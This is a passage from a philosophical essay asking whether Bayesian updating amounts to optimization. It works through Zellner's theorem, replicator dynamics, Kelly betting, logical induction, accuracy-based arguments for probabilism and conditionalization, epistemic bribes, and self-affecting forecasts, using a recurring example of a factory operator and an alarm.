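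Bayes's rule also minimizes more than one independently stated objective. In *Characterization of the Bayesian Posterior Distribution in Terms of Self-information*, Dall'Aglio and Hill (2018) use self-information, which is −log₂ of an event's probability, so an event with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits. Replacing the prior and the likelihood with a single distribution loses some self-information, and they prove that the posterior minimizes the largest such loss. For the operator, with the likelihoods scaled to add up to 1, the largest loss is 1.15 bits at the posterior, 1.74 bits at certainty of a fault and 2 bits at an unchanged 0.4. Certainty is therefore better than not updating by this measure, but worse by Zellner's. If an operator always gives the Bayesian answer, we can't tell from the answers which of these quantities they are minimizing, if either.

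A recent result strengthens this worry. In *Coherent Information Deletion*, Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) ask what someone should believe after removing evidence they have already used. Suppose the operator learns that the alarm was a scheduled drill. Dividing the credences 2/3 and 1/3 by the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.3, then rescaling, returns the credence in a fault to 0.4. Montcho and colleagues show that this update also minimizes an objective made from relative entropy, but with a minus sign on the misfit term. If learning and unlearning are both minimization, then finding a clearly stated quantity that an update minimizes is fairly weak evidence about what the update is for.

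### Populations and bettors

The last section noted that a population of two types, which leave 0.9 and 0.3 offspring on average, changes in the same proportions as the operator's credences. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, states the general match. The replicator equation is a simple model of natural selection in which

next share = current share × fitness ÷ average fitness

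This becomes Bayes's rule if we read "share" as credence, "fitness" as likelihood and "average fitness" as the overall probability of the evidence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same correspondence and called Bayesian updating an especially simple case. A type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, but the probability that a faulty machine sets off an alarm doesn't depend on anyone's credence in a fault.

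Zellner's theorem also covers populations, because the arithmetic is the same. The shares of each type in a generation minimize the average of −ln(fitness) plus the relative entropy from the previous generation's shares. This can happen without any animal having a belief. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes models in which the players reason by Bayes's rule from a model in which the replicator equation is itself the update.

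A minimum in each generation doesn't imply steady progress over many generations. Harper proves that the relative entropy between a fixed mix of types and the current population keeps falling near that mix if and only if the mix is evolutionarily stable. This means that the mix does better against nearby populations than they do against themselves. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) traces such results to earlier work by Akin and others. If three types beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, their shares can cycle indefinitely without approaching any fixed mix, even though each generation still solves the one-step minimization problem.

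The second parallel comes from betting. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a Kelly bettor as someone who tries to maximize the expected logarithm of their long-term wealth. Suppose two Kelly bettors trade tickets that pay $1 if the alarm sounds. One has $40 and gives the alarm a probability of 0.9, and the other has $60 and gives it 0.3. The market price is the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth, or $0.54. The first bettor stakes $31.30 on the alarm, and the second stakes $26.67 against it. If the alarm sounds, the first bettor wins the second's $26.67 and ends up with $66.67, or 2/3 of the money.

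*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that wealth always moves between Kelly bettors exactly as credence moves between hypotheses under Bayes's rule. Here the proportional response results from maximizing, since each bettor chooses the stake with the highest expected log wealth. But each bettor optimizes a bet given a fixed belief, and the updating happens only in the distribution of wealth.

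Demski's contrast therefore depends on what one compares. Bayes's rule responds proportionally across hypotheses, without picking a winner, but among whole assignments of credence it picks the one that minimizes the objective function. Both descriptions are correct, and the betting example shows that a single process can involve both at once. So calling an update a "proportional response" is not enough to rule out calling it optimization.

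### Ways of computing a posterior

Knoblauch and colleagues go further, writing that anyone who bases their inferences on a Bayesian posterior "conducts inference by solving an optimization problem". The posterior is the solution to an optimization problem, but a program that computes it doesn't necessarily optimize, because different programs reach the same posterior in very different ways.

The operator's own method is exact enumeration, which works through every hypothesis in turn and involves no search, as the last section explained. It works well for a short list of hypotheses, but in many statistical models the total to divide by (0.54 in the example) is too hard to calculate.

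Sampling avoids this total. In a standard version, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a program moves from hypothesis to hypothesis and keeps a record of where it has been. For the machine after an alarm, the program can follow two instructions:

- From "not faulty", always move to "faulty".
- From "faulty", move to "not faulty" with probability 0.18 ÷ 0.36, or 1/2, and otherwise stay put.

In the long run, the program spends two thirds of its steps at "faulty" and one third at "not faulty", which are the posterior credences. It needs only the ratio of the two products, not their total, and it doesn't look for a minimum. Without the second instruction, the program would search for the most probable hypothesis, reach "faulty" and stay there, which is the mistake the overconfident operator made in the first section. Sampling does arguably pass Flint's test, because moving the program to a different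 hypothesis partway through doesn't change its long-run record.

A gradient-based program actually minimizes. It starts with some credence, calculates which small change would lower the total cost fastest, makes that change and repeats. If it starts at 0.4 and moves by a tenth of the slope each time, its credence in a fault goes to 0.51, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64, and approaches 2/3. If somebody overwrites the credence partway through, the program corrects it without needing another alarm, which the enumerating operator could not do.

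Variational inference usually works this way, with the search restricted to distributions of a convenient form. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that its answer is the best distribution of that form, judged by Zellner's objective. They admit that other approximations often do better in practice, and suggest that in those cases either the objective doesn't capture what people want from their beliefs or the restriction excludes every good approximation. The first explanation resembles Demski's point about machine learning, that the quantity a program lowers is often a stand-in for what its users want.

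So whether a system optimizes when it updates depends on which of these methods it uses, and Zellner's theorem can't settle that.

### Uncertain evidence

So far the operator has been certain that the alarm sounded. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, has a version of the minimization argument that makes this assumption explicit. Before the test, the operator has credences in four combinations:

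| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Not faulty | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Hearing the alarm reduces both entries for silence to zero. Toda's rule is to be as conservative as possible, which means choosing the credences that satisfy this constraint and have the lowest relative entropy from the old ones. These are 0.36/0.54 and 0.18/0.54, so the rule is again Bayes's. The argument for conservatism is that anyone willing to abandon their prior too easily shouldn't have adopted it. The operator minimizes only the change in their beliefs, with the evidence as a constraint and no misfit term.

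Now suppose the factory is noisy, and the operator comes away with a credence of 0.8 that the alarm sounded. Bayes's rule in its usual form doesn't apply, because there is no evidence the operator is sure of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The operator keeps the credence in a fault given an alarm (2/3) and the credence given silence (0.087), and averages them using the new credences in alarm and silence:

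0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0.087 = 0.55

Jeffrey's rule also minimizes relative entropy from the original table, among all the ways of filling in the four boxes so that the alarm column adds up to 0.8. It multiplies every number in a column by the same factor, and changing the proportions within a column would only increase the relative entropy. Toda's conservatism therefore extends to uncertain evidence, with a probability of 0.8 in place of certainty.

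But the minimization doesn't supply the 0.8. The operator got that number from listening, and the rule doesn't determine whether it should have been 0.7. Some Bayesians would say that the operator must be certain of something, if only of having had a particular experience, and should update on that. Demski objects that the operator's probabilities would then have to cover everything that can go wrong between the alarm and the experience, including faults in their hearing and memory. A person or a computer can rarely model all of this, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that some hypothesis being considered correctly describes the world, including those faults.

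Radical probabilism, which Demski adopted from Jeffrey, goes further and allows credences to change without any proposition that represents the evidence. The operator might think about the machine for an hour, notice nothing new and lower their credence in a fault from 0.4 to 0.25. One can still describe this as a Bayesian update on "virtual evidence", an imaginary signal that is twice as likely if the machine is sound as if it is faulty. Any change of credence can be described this way unless it starts from zero.

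That makes the triviality objection much stronger. Zellner's theorem also applies to virtual evidence, so the change in belief after the hour of thinking minimized a misfit term plus relative entropy. But here one works out the likelihoods from the change after it has happened, so a change made on a whim would also minimize an objective of this kind. In the alarm example, the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3 were fixed before the test, so a wrong update by the operator would not have minimized the objective. With virtual evidence, the objective can be specified only after the change, which is probably the best sense in which radical probabilism is "even less" about optimizing than Bayes's rule, as Demski claimed in 2020.

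Radical probabilism still restricts how beliefs may change, commonly by requiring a person's credence to equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. Suppose the operator's credence in a fault is 0.4 today and is sure to be 0.5 tomorrow, and the operator buys and sells bets at those prices. A bettor could spend $0.40 today on a ticket that pays $1 if there is a fault and sell it back for $0.50 tomorrow, at no risk. Bayesian updating on the alarm meets the requirement, because 0.54 × 2/3 + 0.46 × 0.087 is 0.4. So does an hour of thought that is equally likely to end at 0.3 or 0.5. The requirement is a constraint rather than an objective, because it excludes some ways of changing one's mind but doesn't rank the rest.

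### Logical induction

The case for updating without new evidence is strongest in mathematics. Someone who wonders whether a particular large number is prime already has all the evidence, and can become more confident only by thinking. Bayes's rule is little help here because ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed a standard for such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat credences as prices in a market, where a ticket for a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a program that uses each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell, and its running time can grow only as a polynomial in the number of days. The beliefs fail this standard if any such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

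This is more permissive towards traders than the traditional betting arguments for probability theory, in which a bettor must be guaranteed a profit. Imagine a trader that buys whenever the price of a statement falls to $0.30 and sells whenever it rises to $0.70. If the price stays low after a purchase, the trader may lose $0.30. But if the price kept swinging between the two levels forever, the trader would make $0.40 on every round trip, and its total profit would grow without limit. Demski uses this example to explain why beliefs that meet the standard must eventually settle down.

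Many sequences of prices meet the standard for logical induction, and the standard doesn't rank them. In that respect, logical induction is further from optimization than Bayes's rule, which gives a single minimizer once the prior and the likelihoods are fixed.

The algorithm in Garrabrant's paper, by contrast, runs an internal search with a pass-or-fail test. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, capping how much each can lose, and tries candidate prices until it finds some at which the combined trader could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this would count as optimization for the same reason that a search for a proof does, even though the resulting beliefs don't maximize anything.

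## Theorems that treat accuracy as the goal of belief

The derivations in the last section recover Bayes's rule by minimizing quantities such as relative entropy, which depend on the old credences and the evidence but not on what is true. Epistemic utility theory uses accuracy instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), its arguments start with a score for how good a set of credences is in each possible state of the world. They then derive a norm of belief by applying a rule from decision theory, such as the rule against choosing an option when some alternative is certain to be better. If these arguments work, belief has an objective, and the norms of belief describe how to pursue it.

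The most familiar score is squared error, also known as the Brier score. The penalty is the squared distance between a credence and its ideal value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An operator with a credence of 0.4 that the machine is faulty receives a penalty of 0.36 if it is faulty and 0.16 if it is sound.

### The dominance argument for probability

Suppose an operator has a credence of 0.6 that a machine is faulty and 0.6 that it is not. These credences break the laws of probability because they add up to 1.2. A traditional objection is that the operator would pay $0.60 for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if the machine is faulty and the other paying $1 if it is not, and so would be certain to lose $0.20. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) wanted an objection to the beliefs themselves, since losing money is a practical problem and not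 obviously a failure to represent the world correctly.

He argues that such credences are less accurate than they need to be. If the machine is faulty, the operator's errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.52. If it is sound, the errors are swapped and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50 in both cases. They dominate 0.6 and 0.6 because they are more accurate whatever is true.

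A graph with the credence in "faulty" on one axis and the credence in "not faulty" on the other shows why this works in general. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the squared error is the squared distance to that corner. The pairs that obey the laws of probability lie on the straight line between the corners. For any point off the line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both corners, by Pythagoras's theorem. For (0.6, 0.6), that point is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance between them, 0.02, equals the improvement in the score. From a point on the line, moving closer to one corner means moving away from the other.

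Joyce proves the result for every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. One is that moving a credence closer to the truth, without changing the others, always improves accuracy. This condition rules out calibration, which compares credences with frequencies. Suppose two of four machines are faulty. An operator who has a credence of 0.5 that each machine is faulty is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are. A second operator has a credence of 1 for each faulty machine, and credences of 0.1 and 0 for the two working ones. These credences are all closer to the truth, but they are slightly miscalibrated, because the machine given 0.1 is not faulty.

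The dominance argument shows that something is wrong with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, but it gives less guidance about what should replace them. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The obvious correction is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3. But this makes the squared error worse if the coin lands tails (0.98 instead of 0.65), so the new pair doesn't dominate the old one. Credences of 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails do dominate, but like every other dominating pair, they move the credence in heads away from the known chance of 0.7.

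Taking the reduction of error literally as a goal also has odd results. An operator with a credence of 0.5 in both "faulty" and "not faulty" can cut the total error from 0.50 to 0.25 by having no opinion about "not faulty". Averaging the errors removes that incentive but creates another, because an operator whose only credence is 1 in "the machine is either faulty or not faulty" has an average error of zero. So it seems that we can use the score to compare ways of answering a question only after something else has settled which questions to answer. The argument also assumes that credences don't affect what is true, which sets aside cases where a person can become more accurate by believing against the evidence.

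### The best plan for updating

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, applied the idea to changes of belief. Conditionalization is the philosophers' name for updating by Bayes's rule when a person learns something for certain. Greaves and Wallace considered plans that assign new credences to each piece of evidence a person might receive. For the operator, a plan consists of a credence a in a fault after an alarm and a credence b after silence. Weighting each possible squared error by the operator's credences before the test gives

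expected error = 0.36(1 − a)² + 0.18a² + 0.04(1 − b)² + 0.42b²

The first two terms are the penalty that the grid-searching program minimized in the discussion of definitions. The operator can choose a and b separately, and the best choices are a = 2/3 and b = 0.087, as Bayes's rule prescribes.

| Plan | Credence after an alarm | Credence after silence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
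| Ignore the test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Become certain of the likelier hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 0.220 |
| Follow Bayes's rule | 0.667 | 0.087 | 0.157 |

The operator can use the same calculation to decide which test to run. A less reliable alarm, which sounds with probability 0.6 on a faulty machine and 0.4 on a sound one, would reduce the expected error only from 0.240 to 0.231. Here accuracy is an objective for an action, because the operator compares tests and picks the one with the lowest expected error.

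Greaves and Wallace's proof covers every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score better than any others.

But the expectation uses credences the operator already holds. Suppose a superstitious operator starts with a credence of 0.9 in a fault. Updating by Bayes's rule leads to 0.96 after an alarm and 0.56 after silence, and this operator expects that plan to have an error of only 0.068. The operator who started at 0.4 expects the superstitious operator's plan to have an error of 0.308, which is worse than ignoring the test. Each expects their own plan to do best, so the theorem, which shows only how to update from a starting credence, gives neither a reason to switch.

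Joyce had already noticed a related limit. An argument that credences should obey the laws of probability can't rely on expected accuracy, because an expectation makes sense only if the credences already obey those laws. An operator with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would be averaging with weights that add up to 1.2. Joyce therefore relied on dominance, which doesn't require weighing possibilities against each other.

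This is direct evidence that belief comes before optimization, in the sense that optimization requires beliefs as an input, even when the goal is to optimize belief. Justifying the starting credences by their own expected accuracy would require further credences, which would also need to be justified.

### Dominance without a starting point

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why people should use their present credences to choose a plan. If the reason is that the evidence supports those credences, the expected-accuracy argument applies only to people with well-supported credences. The argument also assumes that people should maximize expected value, which some decision theorists deny because they think it can be rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

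They instead score the starting credences and the plan as a package, adding the inaccuracy before the evidence to the inaccuracy after it. They prove that for any package that departs from Bayes's rule, some package that follows it is more accurate whatever happens. If a package follows the rule and its starting credences also obey the laws of probability, no other package is more accurate in every case.

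For example, an operator who knows how the alarm behaves has credences of 0.36 and 0.04 in a faulty machine with an alarm and with silence, and 0.18 and 0.42 in a sound one. But this operator plans to ignore the test and keep a credence of 0.4 in a fault. A rival has credences of 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 in the same four combinations, and follows Bayes's rule, which gives a credence in a fault of 0.5 after an alarm and 0.3 after silence. Adding the squared errors over the four combinations, before and after the test, gives these totals:

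| What happens | Operator who ignores the test | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Faulty, silence | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| Sound, alarm | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Sound, silence | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The operator starts with credences on which the alarm is informative, but plans as if it were worthless. Pettigrew and Briggs call this kind of mismatch an inconsistency, which is a more serious fault than taking a bet with poor odds.

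The rival isn't a good model to follow, though, because its credences imply that the alarm sounds with probability 0.625 on a faulty machine and 0.42 on a sound one, and the operator knows that the true figures are 0.9 and 0.3. The sensible repair is to keep the starting credences and change the plan. That repair doesn't dominate, because it raises the total error from 1.98 to 2.93 if a faulty machine stays silent. As with the trick coin, the operator needs the evidence to tell which repair to make.

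Pettigrew and Briggs accept a similar limit on what they have proved. Someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them cheaply in the afternoon has less money than if they had done neither. But changing one's mind isn't irrational, so buying the tickets doesn't oblige anyone to keep them. Likewise, having certain credences before the test doesn't by itself oblige the operator to update from them. The theorem only counts against the combination of having those credences and later failing to update from them. A sceptic can also deny that accuracy at different times should be added together, and Pettigrew and Briggs say they are unsure how to settle this.

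### How much depends on the score

All of these results depend on the choice of score. Suppose the operator has a credence of p in a fault and wonders how well some credence x would do. The expected squared error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when x equals p, so squared error is a proper scoring rule. For absolute error, which leaves out the squaring, the expected value is

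p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

If p is more than 1/2, this keeps falling as x rises, and the best credence is 1. With p at 2/3, the two scores give opposite advice:

| Credence in a fault | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Absolute error also reverses the ranking of the two best plans for the test. Becoming certain of the more likely hypothesis has an expected absolute error of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for following Bayes's rule. So trying to be as accurate as possible can lead to the overconfidence that left an operator unable to learn from a second test.

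Joyce's dominance argument fails too. The absolute errors of the credences 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 1 whether the machine is faulty or sound, and so do those of 0.5 and 0.5. For any pair of credences from 0 to 1, the total error if the machine is faulty and the total error if it is sound add up to 2, so no pair can have a lower total error than another in both cases.

### Does a proper score assume its conclusion?

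If only some scores support the laws of probability and Bayes's rule, choosing one of those scores may amount to assuming the norm being defended. This objection seems too strong against the dominance argument, because propriety concerns only people whose credences already obey the laws of probability, and it takes a substantial proof to show from this that all other credences do needlessly badly.

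The charge is stronger against the expected-accuracy argument for updating. After an alarm, the operator weights the errors by 0.36 and 0.18, which are in the same ratio as the Bayesian credences of 2/3 and 1/3. With those weights, a credence of 2/3 must get the best expected result under a proper score. This conclusion follows almost entirely from propriety and the decision to use the old credences as weights, so it matters whether there is an independent reason to want a proper score.

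Joyce originally replied that his six conditions follow from what accuracy is. One of them requires that the midpoint between two different but equally accurate sets of credences be more accurate than either. He argues that it would be absurd for someone to lose accuracy by changing their credences and then regain it by making the same change again. But absolute error violates this condition without producing that absurdity. If the machine is faulty, the total error stays at 0.6 as credences move from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.8, 0.4). Maher argues in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

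Joyce made a different argument in 2009, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He assumed that any credences that obey the laws of probability are the only rational response to some body of evidence. For example, an operator who knows only that the chance of a fault is 2/3 should have a credence of 2/3. If the score were not proper, the operator could expect another credence to do at least as well and could rationally switch to it, so 2/3 would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. Even if it succeeds, Joyce chose the score using a prior judgment about what the evidence supports, so the argument is poor support for the view that the goal of accuracy explains why people should follow the evidence.

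A third reply bases the score on decisions. Ben Levinstein, building on mathematical work by Mark Schervish, measures a credence's accuracy by how useful it is across the choices it might guide. Suppose that running a faulty machine costs 100, and that the cost of stopping it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An operator with a credence of x that the machine is faulty stops it whenever stopping costs less than 100x. Compared with someone who knows the truth, this operator loses on average 50(1 − x)² more if the machine is faulty and 50x² more if it is sound, which is 50 times the squared error in each case. An operator whose credence is 2/3 can expect to lose 11.1 by acting on it, and 16.7 by acting as if a fault were certain. Other assumptions about the likely costs lead to other proper scores.

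This is probably the most convincing reason to prefer a proper score, because it explains what goes wrong with overconfidence. But it treats accuracy as valuable because it helps us choose well, and Joyce wanted a defence of probability that didn't appeal to practical benefits. It also gives little reason to value accuracy to the operator from the first section, who is leaving tomorrow and doesn't care about the machine.

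Trying to minimize absolute error also has a practical problem. Someone whose credence is 2/3 would expect certainty to be more accurate and so become certain, but they would then no longer have the credence that gave them a reason to change. Proper scores avoid this problem because people who use them never expect other credences to score better than their own. That counts in favour of proper scores, but as a reason about how beliefs should work, not about closeness to the truth.

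### Good enough instead of best

Belief could aim at accuracy without maximizing it. Pils (2022), in *A Satisficing Theory of Epistemic Justification*, holds that a complete set of rules for forming beliefs is justified if following it achieves enough of what is epistemically valuable, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. How much is enough depends on the practical context. A belief that follows a justified set of rules is justified relative to that set.

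Suppose the operator uses a rule of thumb that sets the credence in a fault at 0.7 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence. Its expected squared error is 0.1572, compared with 0.1565 for Bayes's rule. If we apply Pils's idea using this score and a threshold of 0.16, both rules are justified. By Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem, the rule of thumb is dominated when combined with a starting credence of 0.4, but a dominated rule can still be good enough.

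This differs from the economist Herbert Simon's better-known idea of satisficing, which is a response to limited information. On Pils's view, the operator may use the rule of thumb even while knowing that Bayes's rule is more accurate, just as a person may buy their mother a present while knowing that the money could do more good elsewhere. Someone who wants to maximize epistemic value may also accept sources that are sometimes wrong, because believing only perfectly reliable sources would miss many truths. But when two sources are both reliable enough, Pils's view allows a believer to use either, whereas maximizing requires using the better one.

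Pils rejects maximizing mainly because he thinks it demands too much. He discusses physicists who kept their older beliefs when the evidence, correctly interpreted, already favoured Einstein's theories. A maximizing theory would count them as unjustified for missing what took exceptional insight to see. That seems harsh, although one could also say that their beliefs were unjustified but that they were not to blame. A drawback of Pils's view is a kind of relativism, which he accepts. After the same alarm, one operator could be justified in a credence of 0.7 and another in 0.65, relative to different rules that both pass.

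If Pils is right, belief formation can have a goal without being optimization in the sense of seeking the best result. Trying out rules until one passes the threshold would still fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it is a search with an explicit test. Following the chosen rule afterwards involves neither searching nor maximizing.

Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, defends the view that a belief is justified if a person forms it in a way conducive to truth. But he denies that this commits anyone to promoting true beliefs in the way some ethical theories require people to promote the good. Jane Friedman had objected that ordinary norms don't require people to have as many true beliefs as possible. Gélineau replies that her objection assumes epistemic value works like value in ethics, when epistemic value is only a placeholder. He also thinks the value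 of truth explains only some norms of belief, and that others come from the proper functioning of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs.

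## Thought experiments in which seeking accuracy departs from following evidence

The theorems in the last section assume that credences don't affect what is true. When they do, a person can sometimes become more accurate overall by believing something against the evidence. Such cases test epistemic consequentialism, the view that a rule for forming beliefs is correct because of the accuracy it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes the view as putting the epistemic good before the epistemic right.

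Cases where a false belief has practical benefits are a weak test of whether seeking accuracy departs from following evidence. In *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, Bondy (2012) borrows the example of Alexei, who has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful. He knows that if he doubts her he will behave coldly and the marriage will end, so he believes her when she says everything is all right. That may be a sensible way to save the marriage, but the belief is still an irrational response to the evidence. A consequentialist about belief can agree, because saving the marriage is not a gain in accuracy. Cases where the reward is also accuracy are harder for the consequentialist.

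### The garden of imps

Hilary Greaves described the best-known case in 2013. Emily is walking through a garden and can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she fully believes what she sees, each has an even chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. Emily has to form credences in eleven statements, one about each child.

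Whatever x is, her best credence about each of the ten is the chance that the child will come out. If she makes that choice, her expected squared errors are:

| Credence in the child she can see | Credence in each of the ten | Error about the child she can see | Error about the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

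Konek and Levinstein (2019) calculate in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that if Emily's credence that the child is there is x, her total error is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. Denying the child in plain view gives her the largest possible error on that statement, but reduces her error on the rest by 2.5 compared with being certain the child is there. Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe" and thought one is torn about whether taking it is rational.

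The bribe has to be large enough. With only three children in the summerhouse, Emily would have a total error of 0.75 if she believed her eyes, which is lower than if she denied the child was there. With four, her total error is exactly 1 for every value of x. The break-even point also depends on how accuracy is scored, but Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which taking the bribe is the most accurate option.

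Emily's denial seems unreasonable because she can see the child. The fact that people can't usually believe things at will doesn't remove the problem, because the question is whether the denial would be a reasonable belief if she had it.

### Beliefs adopted for their later benefits

The problem also arises without mind-reading. Selim Berker discusses an atheist scientist who can get a grant from a religious organization only by coming to believe in God, because the scientist is too bad a liar to fake it. The grant would fund research that led to many true beliefs. Roderick Firth had raised this kind of objection in 1981. In this case the scientist becomes more accurate only after forming the belief, and might even drop it once the money had come through. The dominance argument by Pettigrew and Briggs adds up inaccuracy at different times, so a gain next year can make up for a loss this year.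 Their theorem sets aside beliefs that affect the world, but someone who thinks total accuracy is what matters has no obvious reason to exclude them.

Berker's diagnosis, which Gélineau describes, draws on the complaint that consequentialism in ethics ignores the separateness of persons, since it allows one person's welfare to be sacrificed for other people's. Berker thinks that theories on which belief aims at truth ignore the "separateness of propositions", since they allow a person to believe one thing irrationally for the sake of true beliefs about other things.

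Gélineau answers Berker much as he answered Friedman, by denying that true beliefs are something to promote. On his view, the scientist's belief in God should be judged by how the scientist arrived at it, and wanting a grant doesn't indicate whether God exists, however many truths the grant leads to.

That answers the scientist example, but another of Berker's examples is harder to answer. Whenever a certain person thinks about a whole number, they believe it isn't prime. For numbers up to a million, they are right about 92% of the time. Their method makes true beliefs likely, but they don't seem justified in believing that 17 isn't prime. There is no bribe in this case, but the true beliefs about other numbers still make up for the false one about 17.

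A defender could describe the method more narrowly, for example as "calling small odd numbers not prime without trying to divide them", which usually gives the wrong answer. But the only obvious reason to prefer this description is that the person had a way to check whether 17 is prime and ignored it. That reason is about evidence, so the defender seems to need a view about evidence before they can say which methods lead to truth.

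### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Public forecasts are common and can have the same problem. Suppose the operator has to announce a probability x that the machine will break down this week. The higher x is, the more nervous the other workers get and the worse they handle the machine, so the chance of a breakdown is 0.1 + 0.6x.

An honest announcement has to match the chance that results from making it, so x = 0.1 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.25. This is a fixed point, meaning that the operator can announce 0.25 and still believe it afterwards. But it doesn't get the best score:

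| Announcement | Resulting chance of a breakdown | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Announcing 0 has the lowest expected error even though it is wrong, as the operator knows, because the chance is then 0.1. Squared error is a proper score, which is supposed to prevent this. To see why it doesn't, we can reuse the last section's formula for the expected error, with the chance of a breakdown in place of the credence p:

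expected squared error = (x − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance)

The first part is the penalty for the gap between the forecast and the event's actual chance, and the second is the penalty for the event's unpredictability. The honest forecast has penalties of 0 and 0.1875, while the forecast of 0 has penalties of 0.01 and 0.09. If forecasts have no influence on the machine, the operator controls only the first part, so honesty is the best strategy. If they do, the operator can accept a small gap in return for a more predictable machine.

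In this example the dishonest forecast happens to help the factory, since it prevents some breakdowns. But if the chance were 0.3 + 0.6x, the fixed point would be 0.75 and the best-scoring announcement would be 1. An operator who cared only about the score would announce that a breakdown was certain, and so raise its chance to 0.9.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes after making it. If the event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design a score whose best report is as close as one likes to a fixed point, meaning a report that the forecaster still believes after making it. They prove that this is impossible with more than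 two outcomes.

Another approach is to keep the score and change how the forecaster uses it. Suppose the operator announces 0 in the first week, observes over many such weeks that the chance is 0.1, and announces that next. The chance then becomes 0.16, so the operator announces 0.16, then 0.196, and so on toward 0.25. At each stage the operator picks the best forecast for the current chance and ignores the forecast's effect on it. Some researchers call this a "stop-gradient", because the operator follows the gradient toward a better score but leaves out the part due to the workers' reaction. Raising the forecast from 0.25 to 0.26 adds about 0.003 to the expected error if we count that reaction, but only 0.0001 if we treat the chance as fixed.

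So the operator reaches the honest forecast by not using an available way to improve the score. Anyone who says that belief aims at accuracy has to explain why it is correct not to use it.

### Scoring beliefs as a fit to the world

One explanation relies on direction of fit, which concerns what should change when a state of mind and the world don't match. Konek and Levinstein base their account on an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the notes. A desire is like the list, because the world should change to match it, whereas a belief is like the notes and should change to match the world.

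According to Konek and Levinstein, this means we should evaluate a state of belief differently from the act of getting into it. An act is good because of what it brings about, so if Emily cares only about accuracy, the best thing she can do is make herself deny that the child is there. A state of belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, and causing the world to match it doesn't make it any better. In their example, God believes that there is light when there isn't. That belief is mistaken even if it causes light to appear a moment later.

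Emily evaluates the act of adopting some credences by weighting each outcome by how probable it would be if she adopted them, but she evaluates the state of having those credences by how probable each outcome is as things stand. Suppose she is currently certain that the child is there and has a credence of 0.5 in each of the ten coming out. As things stand, being certain that the child is not there and that all ten will come out has an expected error of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. Her own credences have an expected error of 2.5, so she has no reason to prefer the other state.

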